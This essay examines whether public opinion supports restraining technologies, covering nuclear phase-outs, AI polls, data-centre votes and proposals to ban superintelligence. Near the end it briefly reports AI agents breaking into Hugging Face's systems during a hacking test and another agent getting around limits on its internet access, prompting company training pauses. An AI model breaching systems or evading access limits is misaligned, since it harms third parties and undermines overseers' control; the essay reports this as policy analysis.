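A person regrets a decision when she thinks she should have chosen differently given what she knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. If she has since learned something nobody could have known then, she may wish things had gone differently without thinking she decided badly. The same distinction applies to a public, but a poll question about whether a closure was "wrong" doesn't separate regret from this kind of wish.

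Only some of the reasons to regret Germany's nuclear closures were known in 2011. Researchers knew about deaths from coal pollution well before Fukushima. In 2007 *The Lancet* published a comparison by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson in which coal power killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power did. Germans who now object to the closures because of those deaths have reason for regret, since they or their government could have looked this up in 2011. Some people had also warned against relying on Russian gas, but nobody in 2011 could have known that Russia would invade Ukraine and the gas would stop flowing in the year the last reactors were due to close.

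High prices can also alarm people. The ARD poll came at the end of a winter when Germans had worried about heating and blackouts, and the share calling the closures wrong was 6 points lower three years later. Different pollsters carried out the two surveys, so the drop may not reflect a change in opinion. Still, any argument for dismissing the votes after Fukushima as panic also applies to polls taken during an energy crisis.

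A majority can also become a minority without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 of every 100 voters support a ban. A generation later, 50 of the 100 have died and 50 younger voters have replaced them. If supporters and opponents died at the same rate and the survivors kept their views, 30 of the survivors support the ban. If 18 of the younger voters also support it, total support has fallen to 48 percent.

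Something like this may have happened in Italy, where support for new plants is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Nobody under 56 was old enough to vote in 1987, so although young Italians have every right to decide differently, their support isn't regret. It also isn't clear which generation judges the danger better. People who lived through Chernobyl may overrate the risk because the memory is vivid, and people who have never seen an accident may underrate it.

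To find regret, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They could ask them whether the decision was right given what was known then, and separately what they would choose now. A record of their original answers would help, because people often misremember how they voted. Among the nuclear cases, the German polls come closest to showing regret, but nobody knows how many of the 53 percent had once supported the phase-out. Prohibition offers clearer examples of people who changed their minds, since some of its backers publicly called for repeal.

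### How hard it is to go back

| Country | What would lift the ban | State of the plants |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Two-thirds of parliament | One, never started |
| Germany | An ordinary law | All closed, dismantling under way |
| Italy | The 2026 law and its decrees | All closed by 1990 |
| Switzerland | A simple majority in the 2027 vote | Four reactors running |

In most of these countries, changing the law is easier than bringing back the plants and the people who know how to run them. A simple majority can permit nuclear power again in Germany, Italy and Switzerland, just as one could have loosened America's ban on beer.

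Switzerland has kept more of its nuclear capability than the other countries because its voters let existing reactors keep running. It still has trained operators, a regulator experienced with operating plants, and two municipalities willing to host a new one. Even so, Michel (2026) reports in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again* that the utility Axpo considers the risks too great to make a new plant a priority, and that its competitor Alpiq considers building one out of the question under present rules. One expert estimate puts the lifetime cost at 5 to 8 billion francs per gigawatt of capacity. If Swiss voters lift the ban in 2027, they may wait 18 years for electricity from a new plant, since one is unlikely to run before 2045.

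Italy has to start almost from nothing. The industry expects one small 300-megawatt reactor to cost €3 billion to €6 billion, according to Gândul's *Italia deschide calea pentru revenirea la energia nucleară*, which relays an Associated Press report. That is €10 billion to €20 billion per gigawatt, excluding grid spending. No such reactor is in commercial use in Europe yet, so the actual cost could be much higher or lower.

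Germany closed its last reactors only recently, but dismantling makes a restart harder every year. According to a study published in 2026, some could return within about four years. *Vier Jahre bis AKW-Comeback?*, a commentary on the site news.de, accepts that much of this is technically possible but argues that the costs would exceed the benefits. Changing course has already been expensive. In 2021 the government agreed to pay utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation, partly for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. A slower decision in 2011 might have avoided some of that. Keeping the old reactors intact for a few years after closing them would also have cost money, but it would have let a calmer parliament confirm or reverse the choice.

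These costs support the argument from tomorrow's majority. But building reactors also commits people who had no say. A new plant may run for 60 years, and its waste stays dangerous for far longer. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 and still keeps their waste in temporary storage because it has never managed to open a permanent site.

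## What the public wants from AI

In September 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled American adults on the speed of AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64 percent called it too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. These results suggest that most Americans would welcome some restraint. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users the same month, a figure that can be used to argue that people want what AI companies are doing.

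CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Respondents mostly wanted to slow AI development, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States needed AI to stay competitive.

### Users who want AI to slow down

Many people who use AI also want it to slow down. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024, and that 27 percent use AI every day. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI is developing too fast. If the people in that poll used AI at a similar rate, at least 36 percent of adults have used AI and also think it is developing too fast, because 72 and 64 exceed 100 by 36.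 Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, may be one of them. She told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments, and she also wants the government to regulate it, especially to protect children.

Even heavy users of AI more often expect it to harm the country than to help it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 17 percent expected AI to affect the country positively over the next ten years, while 42 percent expected harm. Among heavy users, 23 percent expected a positive effect and 34 percent a negative one, compared with 11 and 46 percent among people who don't use AI. Using AI may make people more hopeful, or hopeful people may use it more.

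Many people also judge AI's effect on themselves differently from its effect on society. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 50 percent said AI was good for them, but 57 percent said it was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These answers bear on the fourth premise of the argument from use, that wanting to use a product amounts to wanting what restraint would stop. Most proposals to slow AI would leave today's chatbots running. Using a chatbot shows that someone prefers it, at the price she pays, to having none, but not whether she would rather keep today's systems for ten years or let companies build much more capable ones.

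Upgrading to a newer model doesn't show that a user wanted it to be developed. Suppose today's chatbot is worth $20 a month to her and its successor $30, but developing the successor exposes everybody to a small risk of disaster. She might think the risk is far too high for an extra $10 a month. Once the successor exists, refusing it would lose her that $10 without reducing the risk, so she upgrades and the company counts her as a satisfied customer.

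If hundreds of millions of people keep using AI, they probably benefit from it, and slowing development would delay improvements they would have enjoyed. A government considering restrictions should count that delay as a loss. But use alone can't show that the benefits are worth the risk, because people face the risk whether or not they use AI.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues argue in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that people often want policy to follow their attitudes rather than their behaviour. Many people vote for compulsory recycling, though few recycled before it was compulsory, and dieters pay coaches to push them. This is the same reply as the one about the smoker, but people give up nothing when they express an attitude to a pollster.

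### How the wording affects the answer

Survey results about the speed of AI seem fairly robust across differently designed surveys. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports on a January survey of registered voters about the use of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports on a February survey that let people say they were not sure.

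| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

The share of people who said "too fast" was almost the same in Pew's survey as in the AP-NORC poll, while the other two answers were less common in Pew's. If many people had said "too fast" only because they had to say something, that share should have been much lower in Pew's survey. Polls agree less about who is worried. In a YouGov (2026) survey, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to call the pace about right, but the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

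Questions about bans are harder to interpret. Anthis and colleagues report that 63 percent of Americans in 2023 supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. Their survey asked how far people agreed with statements about policies, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. If 40 in every 100 people favour a ban, 40 oppose it, and 20 have no view but usually agree, about 60 will agree with the statement whether it favours or opposes a ban. Researchers can detect this tendency by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

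A yes-or-no question also can't distinguish support for a permanent ban from support for a conditional one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, commissioned a poll that offered more options. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the survey, which reached 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent wanted it developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

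Together these two groups make up 64 percent, almost the same as the 63 percent who supported a ban in 2023. The samples and questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Even so, a reported majority for a ban could include many people who would lift it under some conditions. By the institute's figures, fewer than a third of Americans support a permanent ban.

The institute released its poll with a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. It also funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses. A sponsor with a cause can choose favourable questions or publish only the polls it likes. Checking whether pollsters with other interests get similar results is more useful than examining the sponsor's motives. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to win the technological competition with China. In that survey,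 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9 percent put speed first.

### What people would give up

The Gallup question doesn't pose a hard trade-off for many respondents, because people who already think AI is developing too fast don't see slower development as a drawback. The 2025 Axios Harris poll offered an even easier choice by asking whether companies should get AI right, even if progress is slower, or rush and risk mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77 percent chose getting it right.

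A poll question would be harder if it mentioned something that people who want restraint also value, such as an earlier cure for a disease, but pollsters have more often used competition with China. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, had YouGov put the China argument to 1,118 Americans in five ways. According to Vox, a majority rejected it each time. In one version, 67 percent wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14 percent disagreed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

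In the CBS News poll, however, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted to slow down. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. The poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said this about competing with China. This suggests many would give up some of the lead, but rating goals separately is easier than choosing between them.

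The majority who want to slow AI also don't necessarily agree on how to do it. When Fox News asked in December who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In January, 63 percent had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Rose (2026) concludes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that most people want action but few agree on what to do first or who should do it.

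Trust also affects support for the policies. In the 2023 data, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* finds that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI and banning its advanced forms, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. Some people who think AI is moving too fast may therefore oppose a specific law because they distrust the officials who would enforce it.

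### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that avoids some of these problems. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied in three ways:

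- whether they put innovation or safety first
- whether governments or technology companies were in charge
- whether the rules were national or international

The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of two proposals at once and work out from people's choices how much each feature matters. A tendency to agree with survey questions can't favour either proposal, and nobody has to answer a direct question about safety. The survey covered AI in the workplace, policing and war, and introduced each subject with a balanced account of benefits and risks.

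Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Since one proposal in every pair wins, this means that safety-first proposals won about 56 percent of the time and innovation-first ones about 44 percent. Some pairs may have had the same aim. If the researchers drew each proposal's aim separately, half of all pairs did, and safety must have won about 62 percent of the remaining contests, because

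½ × 50 + ½ × 62 = 56

That is a clear preference, but much weaker than Gallup's 80 to 9. Inattentive respondents push every such result towards an even split, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger. The gap between the two results still suggests that part of the 80 percent came from Gallup's wording.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. So people outside the United States also want caution, but American evidence probably overstates how cautious the world's population is. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People in five countries preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

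Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than everyone else did. This goes against the usual picture behind the argument from substituted judgement, in which a cautious elite holds back an eager public. Lundgren and Tallberg also argue that the American government's emphasis on innovation and market-led rules fits public preferences worst, including those of Americans.

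The experiment has less to do with holding back AI than it may seem. Rules that put safety first for AI in policing might require testing and human review without slowing anything. None of the proposals would have paused the development of more capable systems, and respondents rated even the less popular ones fairly highly.

### Is AI a product market trap?

In some polls, people say AI is good for the user but bad for society. This resembles the case of the students who kept using TikTok even though they would have paid for everyone on campus to leave it. If AI is a similar trap, people might use it heavily and still wish it did not exist. In two mathematical models, each person can gain by adopting AI while everyone ends up worse off.

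Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, imagine people who work in pairs and share the benefits equally. Each can do the work, leave it to AI, or do nothing. Their analysis depends on model collapse, in which AI systems get worse when companies train them on the output of earlier ones. The more people use AI, the more of its output ends up in the training data, and the less useful it becomes.

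With values the paper uses as an illustration, a person's own work is worth 2.25 to each partner and takes effort worth 2. If everyone works, each person gets

2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5

AI takes effort worth 1.5 instead of 2 and at first does the job equally well, so the first person to use it gets 3. Others copy her, and the quality of AI work falls as they do. People stop switching once half of them use AI, when AI work is worth only 1.75 to each partner. A person then gets 0.25 from her own contribution whether she works (2.25 − 2) or uses AI (1.75 − 1.5), so she has no reason to change. She gets an average of 2 from her partner, the midpoint of 2.25 and 1.75. Her total is 2.25, less than the 2.5 she had before AI existed.

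In the model, AI can leave people worse off because each user saves effort herself, while the falling quality hurts everyone. This result depends on the model's assumptions. If AI's quality doesn't fall with use, the model predicts that AI either helps people or makes no difference. AI also helps with tasks that nobody would otherwise bother to do, such as transcribing meetings. The model assumes that AI work is never better than human work, and it leaves out anything companies do to filter their training data or improve their methods. So far AI systems have improved while their use has grown, so any damage from training on AI output has been smaller than the gains from elsewhere.

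In this model, other people's use makes AI less attractive, as in overfishing, where each boat leaves fewer fish for the rest. So the model doesn't quite describe a product market trap either.

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models users who choose between an AI system and a forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The forum is worth less to each user when fewer people are on it. The AI's answers go out of date until the company retrains it, which costs money. After a while, both options may be poor. Users would be better off if they all returned to the forum, but nobody wants to return while it is empty.

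In the paper's worked example, each user gets a benefit of 1 per round if everyone is on the forum. A freshly trained AI gives a benefit of 3, which halves every round. If the company never retrains it, users get 3 in the first round but only about 0.64 on average in the third. After the sixth round, their total falls behind what the forum alone would have given them. But a company that maximises its revenue in this example would train the AI seven times in 20 rounds, and its users would end up better off than without AI. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove only that, with different numbers, a revenue-maximising company can leave everyone worse off.

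The model assumes there is only one AI company and a forum that never responds. A rival company that trained its AI more often could attract users. Many AI systems can also now look up recent information, which makes old training data less of a problem.

Both papers are mathematical and have no participants, so they can't establish whether people are in such a trap. Economists could find out by repeating the campus experiment with chatbots. A student who uses AI mainly to keep up with her classmates might want $100 to give it up alone for a term, but might pay to have everyone on her course give it up. If she finds it useful for learning, she would want money in both cases.

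### What people think after studying the question

The polls measure stated preferences, and most respondents have probably not studied AI policy. But the wish to slow AI has persisted. About 63 percent of Americans said in February 2026 that AI was moving too fast, and 64 percent said so in September, after AI company leaders had called for a slowdown. Those September warnings can't explain a view that was about as common in February. Support for restricting AI was already high in 2023. If this is alarm, it has lasted for years, though people can also hold uninformed opinions for that long.

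Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, so better-informed people don't seem to be less cautious. This compares different people, so it can't show that learning about AI changes anyone's mind. To test that, researchers need something like Fishkin's deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after discussion.

Some exercises of this type have covered narrower questions about AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, such as whether chatbots should use earlier conversations to improve their answers. A participant who thought that companies should stop building more capable models had little opportunity to say so, just as residents of Cambridge could not use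 the review board to say that genetic engineering was safe but wrong. Britain's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, whose work was published in 2026, also used deliberative research, but on medical uses of AI.

The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that a European Union panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations in November 2026. The panel's subject was the resilience of democracy, and AI was one of many topics, alongside media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness. The recommendations show what participants could agree on after discussion, but not how anyone's opinion changed or whether participants wanted AI development to slow down.

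A deliberative poll on that question would need to present the trade-offs that ordinary polls leave out. Participants could hear what delay might mean for medicine, how likely experts think a disaster is, and whether China would slow down too. They could then rank continuing, slowing and stopping, and repeat the ranking assuming that China continues. Until someone runs such a poll, nobody can say with much confidence whether the majority for slowing AI would grow or shrink if people were better informed. The genetic engineering and GM crop cases provide examples of both.

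### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. Other counts differ slightly because they include different measures or elections. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a tally by the election website Ballotpedia in which 46 of the 47 measures decided so far that year favoured limits. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 residents, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

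Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes all the successful measures as bans or halts, but many were milder. Several applied only to facilities above a power threshold, often 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a limited period, such as 180 days. Others required voters to approve large projects. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that at least six places voted specifically to ban construction. Some full bans passed by wide margins, with 76 percent of the vote in Urbana, Ohio, and 77 percent in Hubbard, Ohio.

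One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, so the local council cannot lift the ban itself, but voters remain free to change their minds.

A town that refuses a data centre gives up jobs and tax revenue. Voters also heard arguments for building, and opponents of the data centres claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The voting results are hard to explain if these restrictions are the judgement of experts.

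It is less clear that people were voting on AI. Campaigners and pollsters mostly mention electricity bills, water, noise, pollution and local control. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, found the same concerns about bills and the power grid in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas. Someone with these concerns might accept a data centre that paid for its own power station and used little water, even if it trained the most capable AI system in the world.

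Views about AI probably contributed as well. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, so not all opponents just want them built somewhere else.

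The elections for Congress and state governments are even weaker evidence, because voters were choosing between candidates with positions on many issues. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that voters' main concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

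How much data centres appeared to matter to voters depended on the poll question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll in which only 3 percent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Voters could choose only one issue in the October question, but could call several crucial in the exit poll. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to gain from the subject.

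The local measures may do little to restrain AI. A developer that one town turns away can try another. National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable as new ones become harder to build, so the measures may partly benefit the companies that own them. More communities in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to vote in December. None of the 41 measures in November was about whether companies should develop more capable AI.

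## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence or slow AI development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

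### Two vetoes

The first condition gives experts a veto over lifting the ban, and the second gives the public a veto. If most people came to want superintelligence while scientists still disagreed about its safety, the ban would stay, and the argument from substituted judgement would apply. The ban would also stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public didn't want it. Britain faced a similar situation in 2004, when ministers followed scientific advice to permit GM maize that few people wanted.

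The statement sets no such conditions for imposing the ban. A legislature could adopt the ban by a bare majority, and a larger majority might later be unable to end it. If "strong" buy-in means two-thirds of the public, just over a third can keep the ban in place, and so can any group of scientists large enough to prevent a consensus. Supporters can argue that a mistaken ban, unlike a mistaken decision to build superintelligence, can be corrected later.

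Scientists would clearly use their veto today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. It is less clear who would count as an expert once opinion had shifted. Many of those who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, and excluding these employees would remove much of the expertise. The city manager of Cambridge had the same trouble finding neutral biologists in 1976.

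The statement's signatories disagree about what it asks for. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal global ban. Some religious leaders signed because they think superintelligence would harm human dignity. Proof of safety might satisfy Russell but wouldn't address their objection, so the second condition matters more for people like them.

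### How anyone would measure buy-in

Polls are inexpensive, and pollsters can repeat them every few months. But the campaign's own use of a poll shows how easily the results can be misrepresented. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from a poll in which 5 percent supported today's unregulated development, so the 95 percent would include everyone who gave any other answer. Opponents could similarly take the 30 percent in that poll who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and announce that 70 percent of Americans don't want a permanent ban.

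The result of a vote is harder to dispute, but the United States has never held a national referendum and has no procedure for one. Someone would also have to decide what people were voting on. A voter might approve one system after its developer published evidence for its safety, and still object to the next one.

It is also unclear which public has to agree. Superintelligence could harm people everywhere, so they all have a claim to be asked. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, while China and India together have about 35 percent. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in the United States, Britain and Germany had the strongest preference for putting safety first, so a worldwide majority might accept superintelligence sooner than an American one. Giving every country a veto would let one small state hold up all the others. In countries where people are afraid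 to criticise the government, polls are poor evidence of whether the public agrees.

Companies can also try to create the buy-in they need. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. Kokotajlo remembers hearing people at OpenAI say that they had to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and stop them from building it. *The Closing Window* warns that companies may use their own AI systems to sway opinion, and mentions a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Campaigners for a ban also try to persuade people. If buy-in means a considered preference, a high poll number after a year of advertising by either side isn't enough to show it. A deliberative poll would be better evidence, because its participants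 hear both sides.

### Dean Ball's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He debated Tegmark in November 2025, and Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball pointed out that a law has to define what it bans. He expects that by about 2030, AI systems will be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, speed up several sciences and reason about law better than any person, without posing the danger Tegmark fears. A broad definition would ban these systems too. The campaign describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks" in the preamble to its statement, but on "most cognitive tasks" in its press release. The systems Ball expects might be banned under the second definition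 but not the first.

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. It could require a company to show independent experts that a system won't help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government, just as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe enough. If the company can't show this, it has to wait. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, and wrongly said it had caused over a hundred thousand American babies to be born without arms or legs. The US regulator refused to approve thalidomide, and most of the roughly 10,000 children the drug harmed were born in other countries. This history supports his argument better than his version does, because the requirement to show that a drug is safe before selling it protected Americans.

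Ball was not persuaded. He said that aviation regulators check an aircraft's parts against detailed standards and don't ask anyone to prove that it will never crash, and that nobody has such standards for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected a regulator with broad powers to use them for other purposes. He wouldn't worry about the result if the nine justices of the Supreme Court had to vote on whether a new model was likely to take over the world. But he thought a panel that included trade unions and other interested groups might block a useful and harmless model because it threatened jobs.

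Ball mainly objected to banning superintelligence until it is proven safe. He doubts anyone can tell whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under such a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, so it would have a monopoly. In his original post, quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because governments already have armies and police. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had asked for a permanent ban. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had taken the conditions for lifting the ban as a concession to people like Ball. But Ball's position is consistent, because a permanent ban wouldn't need an approved group to test whether it could end.

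This objection is strong if only a nearly finished superintelligence can provide the evidence. If theory and experiments on weaker systems are enough, nobody needs to build one to satisfy the scientists. No one knows yet which is true. thezvi adds that "proven" is too high a standard anyway, and that the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement's vagueness. In thezvi's summary, he argued that people can announce a shared goal before working out a plan, and he asked why the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark similarly argued that people were right to want child labour banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

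Alexander's argument is a good reason to sign a vague statement, but not to treat the signatures, or a poll on the same wording, as support for any particular law, since a person who wants superintelligence stopped may still reject every practical way of stopping it.

### What people would be agreeing to

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that shows what a ban might involve. Training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) would be illegal, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, which are advanced AI chips, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s sold for about $500,000. Intelligence agencies would help find existing chips, inspectors would have access to data centres, and governments would forbid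 research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

Most people would never own that many chips, and they could go on using existing AI systems. But the limit on training is stricter than many supporters of a ban on superintelligence may expect. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. A company could keep running a model like that but couldn't train a new one on the same scale.

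The treaty would limit research as well as training because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. According to estimates in *The Closing Window*, the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 100 times the legal limit today would fit under the limit after about four years at the slower rate, or little more than one year at the faster rate. Without limits on research, the treaty would soon stop working unless governments kept lowering the threshold.

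Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades. They accept that it would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, and would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think racing is worse. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could admit other powerful states. The draft keeps the number of decision-makers small so that they can change the rules quickly. This is sensible for enforcement, but people in a country outside the council, such as Brazil, could not get the ban lifted unless the United States and China agreed.

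### Should government wait for the public?

In an interview a month before the statement, Ball told Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the government responding to the people's impulses. He gave superintelligence an 80 to 90 percent chance of arriving within 20 years in the same conversation, according to the 80,000 Hours transcript, so he wasn't assuming it was far off. He worried that early rules would lock in mistakes. Drug regulators, for instance, built their system around trials on large groups, and he thinks this now obstructs treatments designed for a single patient.

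By this standard, the impulse seems to exist, since most Americans have told pollsters for some time that AI is moving too fast. Ball could answer that the impulse should come from harm people have experienced, and that a legislature should examine it before acting. He told Tegmark that America's founders were "deeply distrustful of raw democratic impulse". That is a fair reason not to govern by opinion poll, but it doesn't justify saying that the public hasn't asked for anything.

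Tegmark accepts that waiting for harm before acting worked for fire and cars, but he thinks it fails when one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs. Ball agrees in principle that lawsuits after the fact can't deal with a disaster whose cost exceeds a company's entire value. They disagree mainly about how likely the disaster is. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at well below 1 percent. Tegmark puts the chance that humans lose control at over 90 percent if companies can keep releasing whatever they like. The case for a ban depends largely on which estimate is right, and asking the public doesn't settle that.

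### Who decides now

If nobody restrains AI development, a few companies decide how fast it goes. The Future of Life Institute objected to this in a March 2023 open letter, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but none of the leading developers paused.

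In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their AI training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

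Nobody outside the companies voted on these decisions. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. Molecular biologists also decided for themselves when to end the pause they began in 1974. A company can also drop its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

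In an essay that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among them, and seeking cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. If companies agreed among themselves to slow down, unelected technology leaders would still be making the decision. Users looking forward to a better model could complain that they weren't consulted, as people who fear AI can about the companies' decision to build it.

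President Trump, an elected leader, refused to slow AI development. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and promised a few days later never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he signed a legally unenforceable accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. In polls that month, a clear majority of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

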